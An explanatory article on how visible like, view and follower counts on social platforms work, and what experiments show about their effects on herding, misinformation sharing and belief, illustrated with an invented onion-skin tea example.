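# Like and follower counts on social platforms: social proof, misinformation, polarisation and manipulation

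## What engagement counts are and the four jobs they do

An engagement count is a number that a social platform shows beside a post or an account, such as how many people liked, shared or viewed the post, or how many follow the account. Critics partly blame these counts for the spread of false claims and for hostility between political camps, and they point to a trade in bought likes and followers. According to the trade site Social Media Today, Jack Dorsey, then chief executive of Twitter (now X), said in 2018 that the company had been wrong to focus on like and follower counts because they encouraged the wrong kind of behaviour.

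### Where the numbers came from and who sees them

The first Like button was probably on the video site Vimeo, where *How Vimeo became hipster YouTube* (Pullen, 2011) dates the first click to 17 November 2005. FriendFeed, a small social network, had one by October 2007. Facebook's engineers were working on the same idea that year, but Mark Zuckerberg resisted it. Fortune (2025) reports that he worried about cluttering and cheapening the service. Facebook launched its button on 9 February 2009 with a blog post that presented it as a kind of review, which New Statesman (2015) found rather odd. Facebook extended the button to comments in 2010 and added a wider set of "Reactions" in 2016. According to Wikipedia's *Facebook like button*, the button displays both the number of people who liked an item and a full or partial list of their names. The names, or liker identity, are separate from the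 number, and platforms have since hidden one without the other.

Facebook and Instagram still show like counts by default. In May 2021, Facebook announced that users of both could hide the counts on their own posts or on every post in their feed. According to MacRumors, an Instagram post with a hidden count shows one liker's username followed by "and others". Few people seem to have turned this option on. Threads, a text app also owned by Meta, has a similar option for likes and shares, Social Media Today reported. YouTube shows view and subscriber counts, and TikTok shows like counts. Bluesky shows counts for likes, replies, reposts and followers but, according to Oktopost's *Bluesky Metrics*, not for views.

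X shows like counts and, since December 2022, view counts, which Social Media Today says Elon Musk asked for. In June 2024, X began hiding who liked a post from everyone except the post's author and the users who liked it, who can each see a private list of their own likes. Fortune (2024) reported the day after the change that posts still appeared to show how many likes they had.

Meta has been shifting its emphasis from likes to views. Search Engine Land's *Meta aligns platforms with 'Views' as primary content metric* reports that the company made views the main measure on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and began showing view counts on Threads posts. In July 2026, *Facebook tests view count display for posts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook was putting a view count on the post itself, visible only to the post's creator. The feature is open to creators who use Facebook's Professional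 Mode, with a limited test for ordinary profiles. According to Social Media Today, part of the reasoning is that recommendations now supply more than half of the posts in an Instagram feed, so a follower count predicts a post's reach less well than it used to.

### One post, four jobs

In an invented example, a wellness account with 80,000 followers posts the false claim that tea made from onion skins clears blocked arteries within a week. The post gets 12,000 likes.

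The most familiar job of an engagement count is to show someone scrolling through a feed, alongside the claim itself, how many other people approved of it. In a 2021 announcement, Facebook admitted that hiding likes had annoyed some people in its tests because they relied on the counts to see what was popular. Ben Grosser, an artist at the University of Illinois, built browser extensions that remove every number from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Will hiding 'like' counts and other numbers improve social media?* he recalled that some users realised only after the numbers had gone that they had been following private rules, such as never liking a post with fewer than about five likes. His account is a recollection about people who chose to install an anti-metrics tool, so it doesn't show how common such rules are.

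The author sees the 12,000 too. If her posts usually get 300, she now has fairly strong feedback that miracle cures for arteries do better than her recipes, and she may write more about such cures, whether or not she believes in them.

Follower counts also affect how readers judge the account itself. A reader who has never heard of it can open the profile and see 80,000 followers, which looks like a credential. All of them may have followed without checking whether the account knows anything about arteries, but it is easy to assume that somebody did. Likes have some of the same effect, since an account whose posts regularly get thousands of them looks established.

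The last job, which users don't see, is to help rank posts. Most large platforms use some form of engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by the likes, replies, shares or viewing time each post is predicted to get. Likes already received are among the inputs. The 12,000 likes can therefore help the onion tea post reach people who follow neither the account nor anyone who liked it, and some of those people will like it too.

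Informing readers, rewarding the author and vouching for the account all depend on somebody seeing a number. Ranking needs only the clicks, which the platform has whether or not it displays a total. When X hid liker identity in 2024, it showed users a pop-up message: "Liking more posts will make your 'For you' feed better." *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as separating two layers that public likes had joined, weakening the social signal while leaving the weight of likes in the algorithm intact. The social signal lost only the likers' names, since the total stayed on the post.

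So "hiding likes" can mean several things, and they switch off different jobs.

| Change | Informing readers | Rewarding the author | Vouching for the account | Feeding the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Instagram user hides the like count on a post | Mostly stops | Continues | Continues through the follower count | Continues |
| X hides who liked a post | Total stays, names go | Continues | Continues | Continues |
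| Facebook shows views to the creator only | No change | Gains a number | No change | No change |
| One person installs Grosser's extension | Stops for that person | Stops for that person | Stops for that person | Continues |

Grosser was sceptical of Instagram's early trials, which hid the like count from readers but still showed it to the person who had posted. He thought that authors who could see the count would still let it influence what they posted. He also expected readers to turn to whatever number remained nearby, probably the comment count.

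### False claims and hostile camps

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. The onion-tea post is only misinformation if the account's owner believes its claim, but it is disinformation if she knows it is false and posts it to sell onion skins. A follower who then shares it in good faith is still spreading misinformation. The like count does not show whether the person who posted it meant to deceive.

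Polarisation also comes in two kinds. Ideological polarisation is the distance between political camps on policy, such as tax rates or compulsory vaccination. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people in the other camp. Either can exist without the other. Neighbours who disagree about nearly everything on the ballot can still look after each other's children, and people with similar policy views can despise each other for voting differently. If like counts reward contempt for opponents, the first effect to look for would be affective polarisation, which a survey of policy opinions could miss entirely.

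### Why a stranger's click carries any weight

The effect that the 12,000 likes have on a reader is usually called social proof. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who popularised the term in his book *Influence*, defines it as working out what is correct by finding out what other people think is correct. He doesn't regard it as a defect, because following the crowd normally leads to fewer mistakes than going against it. People rely on it most when they are unsure, but they also respond to signs of a crowd when there isn't one. Cialdini's main example is canned laughter, which viewers say they hate and can easily recognise as fake. In experiments it still made audiences laugh longer and rate the material as funnier, and some evidence suggested that it worked best on poor jokes. Bartenders rely on the same effect when they put a few of their own banknotes in the tip jar, as do people who buy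 likes.

In W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), Cialdini says the key amplifiers of social proof are "multiple others and similar others". The article cites a 1982 study in which charity collectors went door to door with a list of neighbours who had already given. The longer the list, the more likely a resident was to donate. The list supplied both amplifiers, but a like count alone supplies only the first. It shows that 12,000 people approved, but not whether any of them resemble the reader, which seeing who liked the post can reveal. By this reasoning, X removed the second amplifier in 2024 and kept the first.

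People also go along with a crowd for two different reasons, which Deutsch and Gerard separated in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence means accepting what other people say or do "as evidence about reality", because they may know something. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, to fit in or avoid ridicule, and a person can yield to it without believing anything new.

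Their experiment shows how much the second can add. They asked 101 college students to match the lengths of lines, an easy task, after three other people seemed to agree on a wrong answer. Some students sat face to face with the three, who were accomplices of the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while a hidden assistant lit the bulbs that supposedly showed the others' choices. Over two series of 18 judgements, students made an average of 7.08 errors that matched the false majority when face to face, and 5.92 behind the partitions. Another set of partitioned students, who were told that they belonged to a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, averaged 12.47. The lines were no harder to see, but 7 of these 15 students mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others.

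The 5.92 doesn't measure informational influence alone, because many of the partitioned students didn't realise they were anonymous. Still, the comparison applies fairly well to a feed. Someone alone with a phone who sees 12,000 likes from strangers is mostly under informational influence, because she takes the likes as a sign that the claim about the tea may be true. Normative influence comes in when she considers liking the post herself and wonders who will see. Deutsch and Gerard expected that pressure to fall when nobody can identify a person's judgement. X has created roughly that situation for people who like posts, since only the post's author can still see who they are.

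When students wrote down their own answer before learning what the others had said, the average number of errors fell below three, whether or not they were face to face. Platforms instead show a claim and its engagement count at the same moment, so hardly any reader has settled on a view before seeing the count.

### The missing denominator

A reader who sensibly treats the likes on the onion-tea post purely as evidence still can't interpret them without knowing how many people saw it. The like count shows only how many approved. The post shows 12,000 likes in the feed either way, but that is 8% of viewers if 150,000 people saw it and 0.4% if 3 million did.

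Engagement and views can differ widely in practice. Facebook responded to the charge that it was full of disinformation by publishing a list of its most viewed posts, and one of its product managers said that the content with the most engagement "isn't necessarily the content that people most see", as WHYY's *Facebook reveals most viewed posts to rebut claims it's rife with disinformation* reported. Facebook had an obvious interest in changing the measure, but engagement and views are still different counts.

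A view count supplies part of the missing information. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* registers a view when content covers at least half of the screen for at least a quarter of a second, which is barely long enough to read two words. The report counts viewers separately, so one person who sees the same post once a day for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Meta's view counts for Facebook and Threads posts also include repeat views. If the 3 million were views and each person saw the post twice, the share of people who liked it would be 0.8%, not 0.4%.

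The like count in the top half of the fraction is also less reliable than it looks. According to NPR's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024), users who wanted to save a post for later had to like it until Twitter introduced bookmarks in 2018, so some journalists said in their profiles that their likes did not represent their views. The people counted in the bottom half aren't a cross-section of the public either, because a ranking system tries to show the post to people likely to respond. An 8% approval rate among people the feed picked for their interest in home remedies is therefore very weak evidence of what everyone else would think of the tea.

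A like count also doesn't show why people didn't like a post. A cardiologist who read it and thought it dangerous nonsense adds nothing to the count, and neither does someone who scrolled straight past. On X and Threads, readers can at least divide the likes by the views. On Facebook, under the 2026 test, only the woman who wrote the onion-tea post could do that calculation.

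## How a visible count changes what the next person does

A reader who can't tell what 12,000 likes mean may still feel more inclined to add one. If later readers do the same, the total no longer shows what each would have thought alone. Economists call this herding, and it can happen even when no one is foolish. Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 how people who all want the right answer can follow each other to a wrong one, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

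### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, each person follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. For example, a nurse in a waiting room asks patients to say aloud, one at a time, whether onion-skin tea clears blocked arteries, which it does not. Each patient has some private evidence, perhaps a half-remembered biology lesson or an uncle who tried the tea, which is right 70% of the time. They all know that the others' evidence is equally reliable. They start with no leaning either way, they all want to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

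Ann answers first, using only her own evidence, and is right 70% of the time. Ben hears her answer before giving his. If his evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, he has one piece of evidence on each side and tosses a coin. The chance that both correctly say no is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595. The chance that both wrongly say yes is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they disagree.

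Suppose Ann and Ben both said yes, but Cara's own evidence is that the tea is useless. Two yeses in a row are about three times as likely if the tea works as if it doesn't (0.595 against 0.195), while her own evidence favours "no" by only 7 to 3. Combining the two gives a 57% chance that the tea works, so she says yes. She would also have said yes if her evidence had agreed with theirs, so her answer gives Dev no information. He can work that out, so he is in the same position as Cara was and also says yes. Everyone after him does the same, so a hundred yeses contain no more evidence than the first two.

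If Ann and Ben disagree, their evidence cancels out and Cara decides as if nobody had spoken. Each new pair has a 79% chance of starting a cascade, so the chance of no cascade after ten patients is about 4 in 10,000. About 25% of cascades are wrong (0.195 ÷ 0.79).

So a room of a thousand patients ends up with the right answer about 75% of the time, which is hardly better than Ann did alone. They could have done far better if each had written their private evidence on a slip of paper and handed it in. A majority of 11 slips would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of 100 less than once in 10,000. The patients had enough evidence between them, but once the cascade began, their answers no longer revealed it.

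Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wanted to explain why a settled habit can change abruptly after a little public news, such as a health story about oat bran or red wine. Suppose 500 patients have said yes, and the nurse reads out one piece of evidence against the tea, no stronger than the evidence each patient already has. The odds that the tea works fall from about 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. Because the 500 answers together provided less evidence than two independent opinions would, the next patient with private doubts will say no.

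### Where a like count differs

The patients hear every answer in order, so they can tell when the answers stopped carrying information, but someone looking at a feed sees only a total. If ten people with independent evidence all gave the same answer, the odds in its favour would be nearly 4,800 to 1, whereas ten identical answers in a cascade give odds of about 3 to 1. The count is ten in both cases, so a reader who treats each like as a separate judgement will be much too confident. She might also be harder to persuade than the patients were, since one correction seems weak against what she takes to be thousands of separate opinions.

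The patients in the model also hear every "no", which a like count leaves out. They want to be right, whereas someone who likes the onion-tea post loses nothing if the claim is false and may only want to be nice to the author. Her like is therefore weaker evidence than an answer in the waiting room. Many posts are also jokes, songs or holiday photographs, which are matters of taste, while the claim that onion tea clears arteries is either true or false. A reader who dislikes a joke that 12,000 people enjoyed hasn't made a mistake, and if she knows her sense of humour is unusual, she has good reason to ignore them.

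Some of these differences increase herding and others reduce it, so the model can't predict how much herding a like count will cause. Measuring that takes experiments. The model does show that even careful people can herd, and that a large crowd can form on very little evidence.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit song would become a hit again. To test this experimentally, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website and ran eight copies of it at the same time. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands that almost none of them would know. Visitors picked a song from a menu, rated it while it played and could then download it.

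The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, so the researchers used its downloads to measure how appealing each song was when people couldn't see what others had chosen. Everyone else used one of several copies of the site, which the researchers called "worlds", and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time.

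One of the two runs used a grid menu that placed the songs in a random order for each visitor, so the download count was the only sign of popularity. According to *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was then most popular in their world, compared with about 7% for a song of average popularity.

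The other menu was a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. With this layout, the chance of listening to the top song rose to almost 50%, compared with about 5% for a song in the middle.

Early downloads therefore brought a song more listeners, some of whom also downloaded it and so brought it still more. Sociologists call this rich-get-richer effect cumulative advantage. The researchers measured the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has an equal share of the downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has nearly all of them. Across the eight worlds with the random grid, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. With the ranked column, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19 in the independent group. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two menus to the difference in income inequality between countries like France and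 those like Nigeria.

The count can't account for all of that gap. The ranked column also moved popular songs to the top, where people might have clicked on them even without a number. Only the random grid isolates the effect of the count. That effect was smaller but still clear, since downloads were more unequal in all eight of the grid's worlds than in the independent group.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Switching from the grid to the ranked column raised this unpredictability by about 50%, although a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

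The counts seem to have influenced which songs people tried more than what they thought of them. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, with the random grid, visitors who saw counts downloaded 30% of the songs they played, and visitors who saw none downloaded 29%. Those averages could hide opposite effects on popular and unpopular songs. Still, at least half the visitors played no more than one song, so for many of them the experiment consisted almost entirely of choosing what to try.

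Teenagers might be unusually keen to follow one another, so Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-column version with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and from a wider range of countries. Inequality in the two worlds with visible counts was about as high as before, but some of the hits changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds but came fifth and sixth among the older participants. Results also seemed to vary less from world to world than among the teenagers. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because the older participants each played about twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

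In another study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking of songs in an experiment with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A download count is useful to a person facing 48 unknown songs because it contains real information about what others liked. But Salganik and Watts point out that the more people use the count, the less their own downloads add to that information. The final chart therefore reflects partly which songs are good and partly which ones the earliest visitors happened to pick.

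### One extra vote on a comment

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how one vote affects later ones in a five-month experiment on a news site that resembled Reddit. They randomly gave 101,281 comments an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither. MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with an extra upvote was 32% more likely to rate it favourably than if it had received no extra vote. By the end, the comments with an extra upvote had ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to have a very high rating.

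Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site listed comments by time, not by score. The extra upvote therefore changed the number readers saw without moving the comment up the page. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the visible number than the ranked song menu.

The extra downvotes had almost no lasting effect. Some people added their own downvotes, while others upvoted the comment to correct it, and the two responses cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Aral interpreted this to mean that people are more sceptical of negative influence than of positive influence. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiments, wondered whether the site's users were just generous voters, in which case the asymmetry might not appear elsewhere.

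An extra upvote could raise a comment's rating without changing anybody's mind, if it just attracted people who upvote most things. The researchers could check this because they had repeated records of whether each user voted up, voted down or didn't vote. They found that an extra vote in either direction drew attention to a comment and led to more voting in general. But there was little sign that it attracted a different sort of voter, and the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion explains at least a significant part of the effect. "Opinion" here means how someone voted, though, and a person can upvote a comment without believing it.

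The effect also depended on a story's topic. Upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, information technology, general news or "fun". Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether it came from how subjective or how emotional a topic is.

Glenski and Weninger then ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, where a score is upvotes minus downvotes. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It recorded the scores four days later, and the researchers removed the effect of their own votes before comparing the scores.

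| Random vote | Average final score of posts | Average final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | Up 11% | No significant change |
| One downvote | Down 5% | Down 37% |

Upvotes on posts again led to more upvotes, but this time downvotes also had a lasting effect, especially on comments. Reddit's ranking probably explains much of the difference. Unlike the site in the earlier experiment, Reddit ranks posts and comments according to their votes, and by default it showed only the top 200 comments in a thread. In a long thread, a single early downvote could hide a comment from the people who might have corrected the vote. Glenski and Weninger also think upvoted posts gained largely because they were easier to see. Their results are good evidence of how one vote affects a post on Reddit, but they can't separate the effect of the visible count from the effect of the post's position.

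Reddit users don't seem to notice much of this influence. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

### Liking an advertisement and clicking on it

Most of these experiments ended with a vote or a download. The best recent field evidence compares two actions people can take on the same item. *Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment with adverts that appear in a social feed and can collect likes. According to Lin's university (HKUST, 2025), the experiment ran on the Chinese app WeChat and covered 82 adverts and more than 5.5 million impressions, or appearances of an advert on someone's screen. The experimenters randomly showed users an advert with no likes, one like or all the likes it had actually collected.

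Showing one like on an advert raised both liking and clicking by nearly one percentage point, or about one extra like and one extra click for every hundred times the advert appeared. That is a lot for adverts, since most people ignore them. Showing all the likes led still more people to like the advert but, on average, no more to click.

*Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Huang and Lin, 2026) applies Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 distinction between normative and informational influence to likes and clicks. A like is public, so people add one partly to fit in, which is normative influence. A click is private, and people click because they expect to find something worthwhile, which is informational influence. The paper argues that users suspect later likes are mere conformity, so they stop treating them as evidence about the product.

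Huang and Lin's three online laboratory studies give some support to their explanation. Making likes visible to others increased conformity, and suggesting to participants that likes came from peer pressure made them less willing to click. Another possible explanation is that people like adverts for things they don't want to buy. A person who doesn't want a new car may like a car advert but has no reason to click on it, however many likes it has.

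The effect also varied by brand. Additional likes did increase clicks for lesser-known brands, presumably because users had little else to judge by, but made less difference for well-known ones. Socially active users responded more to visible likes than less engaged users did.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary posts. People know that an advert is trying to sell them something, so they may discount its likes more than they would those on a post about home remedies. Social advertising also relies on likes to influence people in the liker's own network, according to the abstract of CUHK-Shenzhen's *Do More “Likes” Lead to More Clicks?* (2024). These likes may therefore have had more influence than strangers' likes, because seeing that a colleague has liked an advert gives someone a reason to join in that likes from 12,000 strangers don't.

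### Which actions counts change, and by how much

The table lists the main effects of showing or increasing a count. Percentage-point figures are absolute changes, and changes in votes are relative to posts or comments that the researchers did not change.

| What people did | What they saw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a song to play | Download counts, songs in random order | 20% chance for the most popular song, 7% for an average one (Salganik and Watts) |
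| Rated a comment | One extra upvote | Next viewer 32% more likely to rate it favourably, final rating 25% higher (MIT News) |
| Voted on a Reddit post | One extra upvote, which also improved its position | Final score 11% higher (Glenski and Weninger) |
| Liked an advert | One like instead of none | Nearly 1 percentage point more, rising further with more likes (HKUST) |
| Clicked on an advert | One like instead of none | Nearly 1 percentage point more, with no further rise on average (HKUST) |

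It is well established that visible counts change what people do, because randomised experiments on several kinds of site have tested this and most found effects in the same direction. It is harder to say how large the effect would be in a feed. The 11% rise in the Reddit experiment would be too small to notice on most posts, which finished with a score of 2 or less. The extra upvote mattered mostly for posts that were doing well anyway, and it made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

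A higher count increases liking more dependably than it increases other actions, probably because liking is quick, free and can be a way of joining in. Once a post shows any sign of approval, a higher count has less effect on actions that take people away from the feed, such as clicking through to a shop. The exceptions are cases where people know very little about what they are choosing, such as songs by unknown bands or adverts for unfamiliar brands. The onion-tea post is closer to these cases than to an advert for a famous car, at least for a reader who has never heard of the account.

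None of these experiments tested whether a higher count makes people believe a claim. The closest result is from *How many others have shared this?* (Epstein, Lin and colleagues, 2022), in which people were more likely to like and share news posts shown with larger random counts. Avram and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect with low-quality sources. But a person can like the onion-tea post, which already has 12,000 likes, without having any view on its claim about arteries.

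## Whether high counts make false claims more believed and more shared

A high count might make people share the onion-tea post without making them believe it, or the reverse. Even on sharing alone, two of the main experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, people were more willing to like and share articles from unreliable sites when the articles had high counts, and the researchers urged platforms to rethink how they display counts. In the other, people who could see counts shared more true news relative to false news than people who couldn't.

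Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared. If the onion-tea post had 12 likes instead of 12,000, fewer readers might share it. Hiding the number could have a different effect, because readers who see "12 likes" learn that few people liked the post, which they wouldn't learn if the count were hidden. An experiment that compares high counts with low ones therefore can't show what would happen if a platform hid them.

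### High and low counts in a fact-checking game

*Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) analysed 19 months of play in Fakey, an online game that looks like a Facebook or Twitter feed. About 8,600 people, most of them in the United States, played rounds that involved about 120,000 news articles. Half the articles came from mainstream outlets such as the BBC and the Associated Press. The rest came from sites that news and fact-checking organisations had flagged as unreliable. These sites tend to publish fake news, conspiracy theories and junk science. Each article had a photo, a headline, a short description and one number for likes and shares combined. The game picked this number at random, up to a maximum of a million, so it was unrelated to the article's quality.

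Players could share, like, fact-check or skip each article. They earned points by sharing or liking mainstream articles and by fact-checking dubious ones. The higher the count shown on a dubious article, the more often players liked or shared it and the less often they fact-checked it. The rank correlation between the count and the rate of liking and sharing was 0.97 for dubious articles and 0.66 for mainstream ones, where 1 is the maximum.

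A correlation of 0.97 shows that the rate of liking and sharing rose consistently with the articles' numbers, but not how far it rose. The researchers grouped the articles by the size of their number (roughly 0 to 9, 10 to 99, 100 to 999 and so on) and worked out the average rate of liking and sharing in each group. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the groups by number matches their order by rate. With seven groups, it would be a perfect 1 whether the rate rose steadily from 20.0% in the lowest group to 20.6% in the highest, or from 20% to 80%.

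This method can produce at most seven groups from numbers up to a million. Avram and colleagues also report that even the correlation of 0.66 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). That result would take more than 20 data points, so their description of the method is probably incomplete.

A second analysis is easier to interpret. The researchers divided the counts into low (under 100), medium, and high (100,000 or more), and calculated how often each player liked or shared dubious articles at each level. The average rate rose from one level to the next by more than chance would explain.

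It is less clear that high numbers helped dubious articles more than mainstream ones. The gap between 0.97 and 0.66 means the rise was more consistent for dubious articles, but not necessarily steeper. In the second analysis, the evidence of an effect on liking and sharing was stronger for dubious articles, while the evidence of an effect on fact-checking was stronger for mainstream ones. High numbers seem to have made players less inclined to check any article, including those that hardly needed checking.

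Fakey also doesn't separate sharing from belief. The instructions told players that sharing or liking an article meant endorsing it, and that fact-checking it meant they didn't trust it. Players who wanted points had to guess whether each article came from a reliable source, and the random number looked like one clue. Deciding whether to share a story with friends is quite different, partly because they might think less of the person who sent it.

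No player saw an article without a count, which is the study's biggest gap. Avram and colleagues suggest that platforms look into hiding counts on some posts, but their results can't show whether that would help. Hiding counts would help if people treat a missing count like a low one, but it could make things worse if low counts currently put people off most false posts.

### Counts compared with no counts

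Epstein and colleagues included a group that saw no like or share counts, which Fakey lacked. They built Yourfeed, a website that looked like an ordinary social feed, and asked 628 Americans to scroll through 120 posts and like or share any they chose. Ninety of the posts were news items, about half true and half false, and the rest were opinion pieces and tabloid stories. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see counts on every post or on none. As in Fakey, the counts were random.

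The researchers compared the two groups on sharing discernment, which is how much more often people share true items than false ones. Someone who shares 10% of true items and 10% of false ones has no discernment. The measure is useful because a change that halves the sharing of everything would reduce misinformation without making anyone better at avoiding it.

Counts improved discernment, although the researchers had expected them to make it worse. The main estimate of the improvement is 0.015 (unstandardised), or 1.5 percentage points. The other estimates can be used to work out roughly how often each group shared each type of news.

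| | True news shared | False news shared | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts visible | 7.4% | 4.8% | About 2.5 points |
| No counts | 6.4% | 5.4% | About 1 point |

Discernment therefore more than doubled, though from a very low starting point. At these rates, a person who saw 45 true and 45 false items would share about 3.3 true and 2.2 false ones with counts, compared with 2.9 and 2.4 without. False sharing fell by about 10%. In experiments, reminding people to think about accuracy has reduced it by a similar amount on average, and researchers generally consider those reminders a promising way to fight misinformation.

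Small changes in the sharing rate can also add up, because each share shows the post to more people who might share it. Suppose every share of a false post showed it to 20 more people. If 5.4% of them shared it, each share would lead to 1.08 more on average, and the post would slowly spread. At 4.8%, each share would lead to 0.96 more, and the post would slowly die out. Real posts don't spread this neatly, but a difference this small can still matter.

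Epstein and colleagues suggest that visible counts made people more engaged and attentive. They didn't test this explanation, but one of their other results fits it. They used a separate group's advance ratings of the posts to predict how often each post would be shared, and how true a post seemed predicted sharing more strongly when counts were visible. The improvement in discernment was similar for people of different ages and political leanings. For likes, the improvement was only about half as large and could have been due to chance.

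The sharing was hypothetical. People who clicked "share" on the research website risked no embarrassment if the story turned out to be false, because their friends never saw it. This applies to both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but the difference might be larger or smaller when friends can see what is shared.

### How a count can hold back one false post and help another

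Among people who saw counts, higher numbers increased the sharing of true and false news by about the same amount. But showing counts at all made people more selective about what they shared. The table shows how the two results are compatible, using the figures published by Epstein and colleagues to estimate how often people would share a post at different share counts.

| Shares displayed on the post | False news shared | True news shared |
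|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| Number hidden | 5.4% | 6.4% |

In one experiment, a false post with no shares did worse when people could see its share count. Showing the count made no difference at about four shares and helped the post at ten. For true news, showing the count made almost no difference at zero shares and helped at higher counts. The four-share crossover is a rough estimate, and few posts in the experiment showed as many as ten shares. But the pattern suggests that visible counts can hold back unpopular falsehoods and help popular ones.

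The overall result would then depend on what numbers people usually see, and those on Yourfeed were small. By the paper's formula, a typical post had about 20 likes and one or two shares, and only about one post in 50 had more than 100 likes. The experiment was therefore, in effect, comparing no number with a small one. In Fakey, about 69% of the numbers were above 100 and about 3% were above 100,000. A feed of posts with thousands of likes might not show the same benefit as Yourfeed, since few of the posts would have numbers low enough to put people off.

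Fakey tested the high counts missing from Yourfeed, but without a control group. Together the two studies suggest that the onion-tea post would spread more readily with 12,000 likes than with 12, but they don't show how readily it would spread with no count displayed. Finding out would require repeating the Yourfeed experiment, which did have a control group, with counts as large and varied as those on a real platform.

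Epstein and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They point out that Fakey let players fact-check every headline, which kept reminding them about accuracy, and such reminders change what people share. This is a fair criticism of Fakey as a model of ordinary scrolling. But a reminder should make people more careful with dubious articles, so it doesn't obviously explain why a high count would sway them more on those articles. Fakey also gives only mixed evidence of this stronger effect, so there may be little of it to explain.

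### Whether people believe the headline

The largest experiment on belief had 7,788 participants, all visitors to the website of Bad News, a game that trains people to recognise misinformation. Before playing, they rated the reliability of made-up misleading headlines, designed to look like tweets, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some saw mostly headlines with more than 1,000 likes and retweets, some saw mostly headlines with fewer than ten, and some saw headlines with the counts cropped out.

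| Counts on the headline | Average reliability rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| High | 2.68 |
| Low | 2.76 |
| None | 3.07 |

The difference between high and low counts was small enough to be chance. But people trusted the headlines noticeably less when they had any counts at all, and they also rated true headlines about a quarter of a point lower when these had counts. Counts seem to have made them more suspicious of everything, whereas on Yourfeed people shared less false news and more true news when posts showed counts.

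The experiment also didn't assign people to groups at random, because the website couldn't do so. Instead, each visitor picked a number from 1 to 3, which decided the headlines they saw. The groups ended up uneven, with 4,411 people in the low-count group and 1,349 in the high-count group. It's hard to see why the number someone picked would affect how they judge headlines, but random assignment would have removed the doubt.

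The same researchers then ran a smaller version with properly random groups and real misleading headlines from the internet. It had 628 participants, coincidentally the same number as the Yourfeed experiment. These headlines were rated 2.64 on average with high counts, 2.62 with low counts and 2.78 with none. The pattern was the same, but the differences were about half as large and could have been due to chance. This time, counts made no difference to ratings of true headlines.

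The researchers suspect that counts made the headlines look more like social media posts, which many people distrust. Visitors to a game about misinformation may be especially wary. In *The Impact of Social Endorsement Cues and Manipulability Concerns*, Lee, Liang and colleagues (2021) prompted some participants to think about how easily people can manipulate likes and shares. Those participants rated a news post as less credible whether or not it had counts, so their doubt about the numbers seems to have extended to the news itself.

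Other experiments have found that high counts do increase belief. In Luo, Hancock and Markowitz (2020), *Credibility Perceptions and Detection Accuracy of Fake News Headlines on Social Media*, participants told real headlines from fake ones with about 51% accuracy, barely better than chance. They found headlines with many Facebook likes more credible, which made them more accurate about real news and less accurate about fake news. High counts on Yourfeed similarly increased sharing of both true and false posts.

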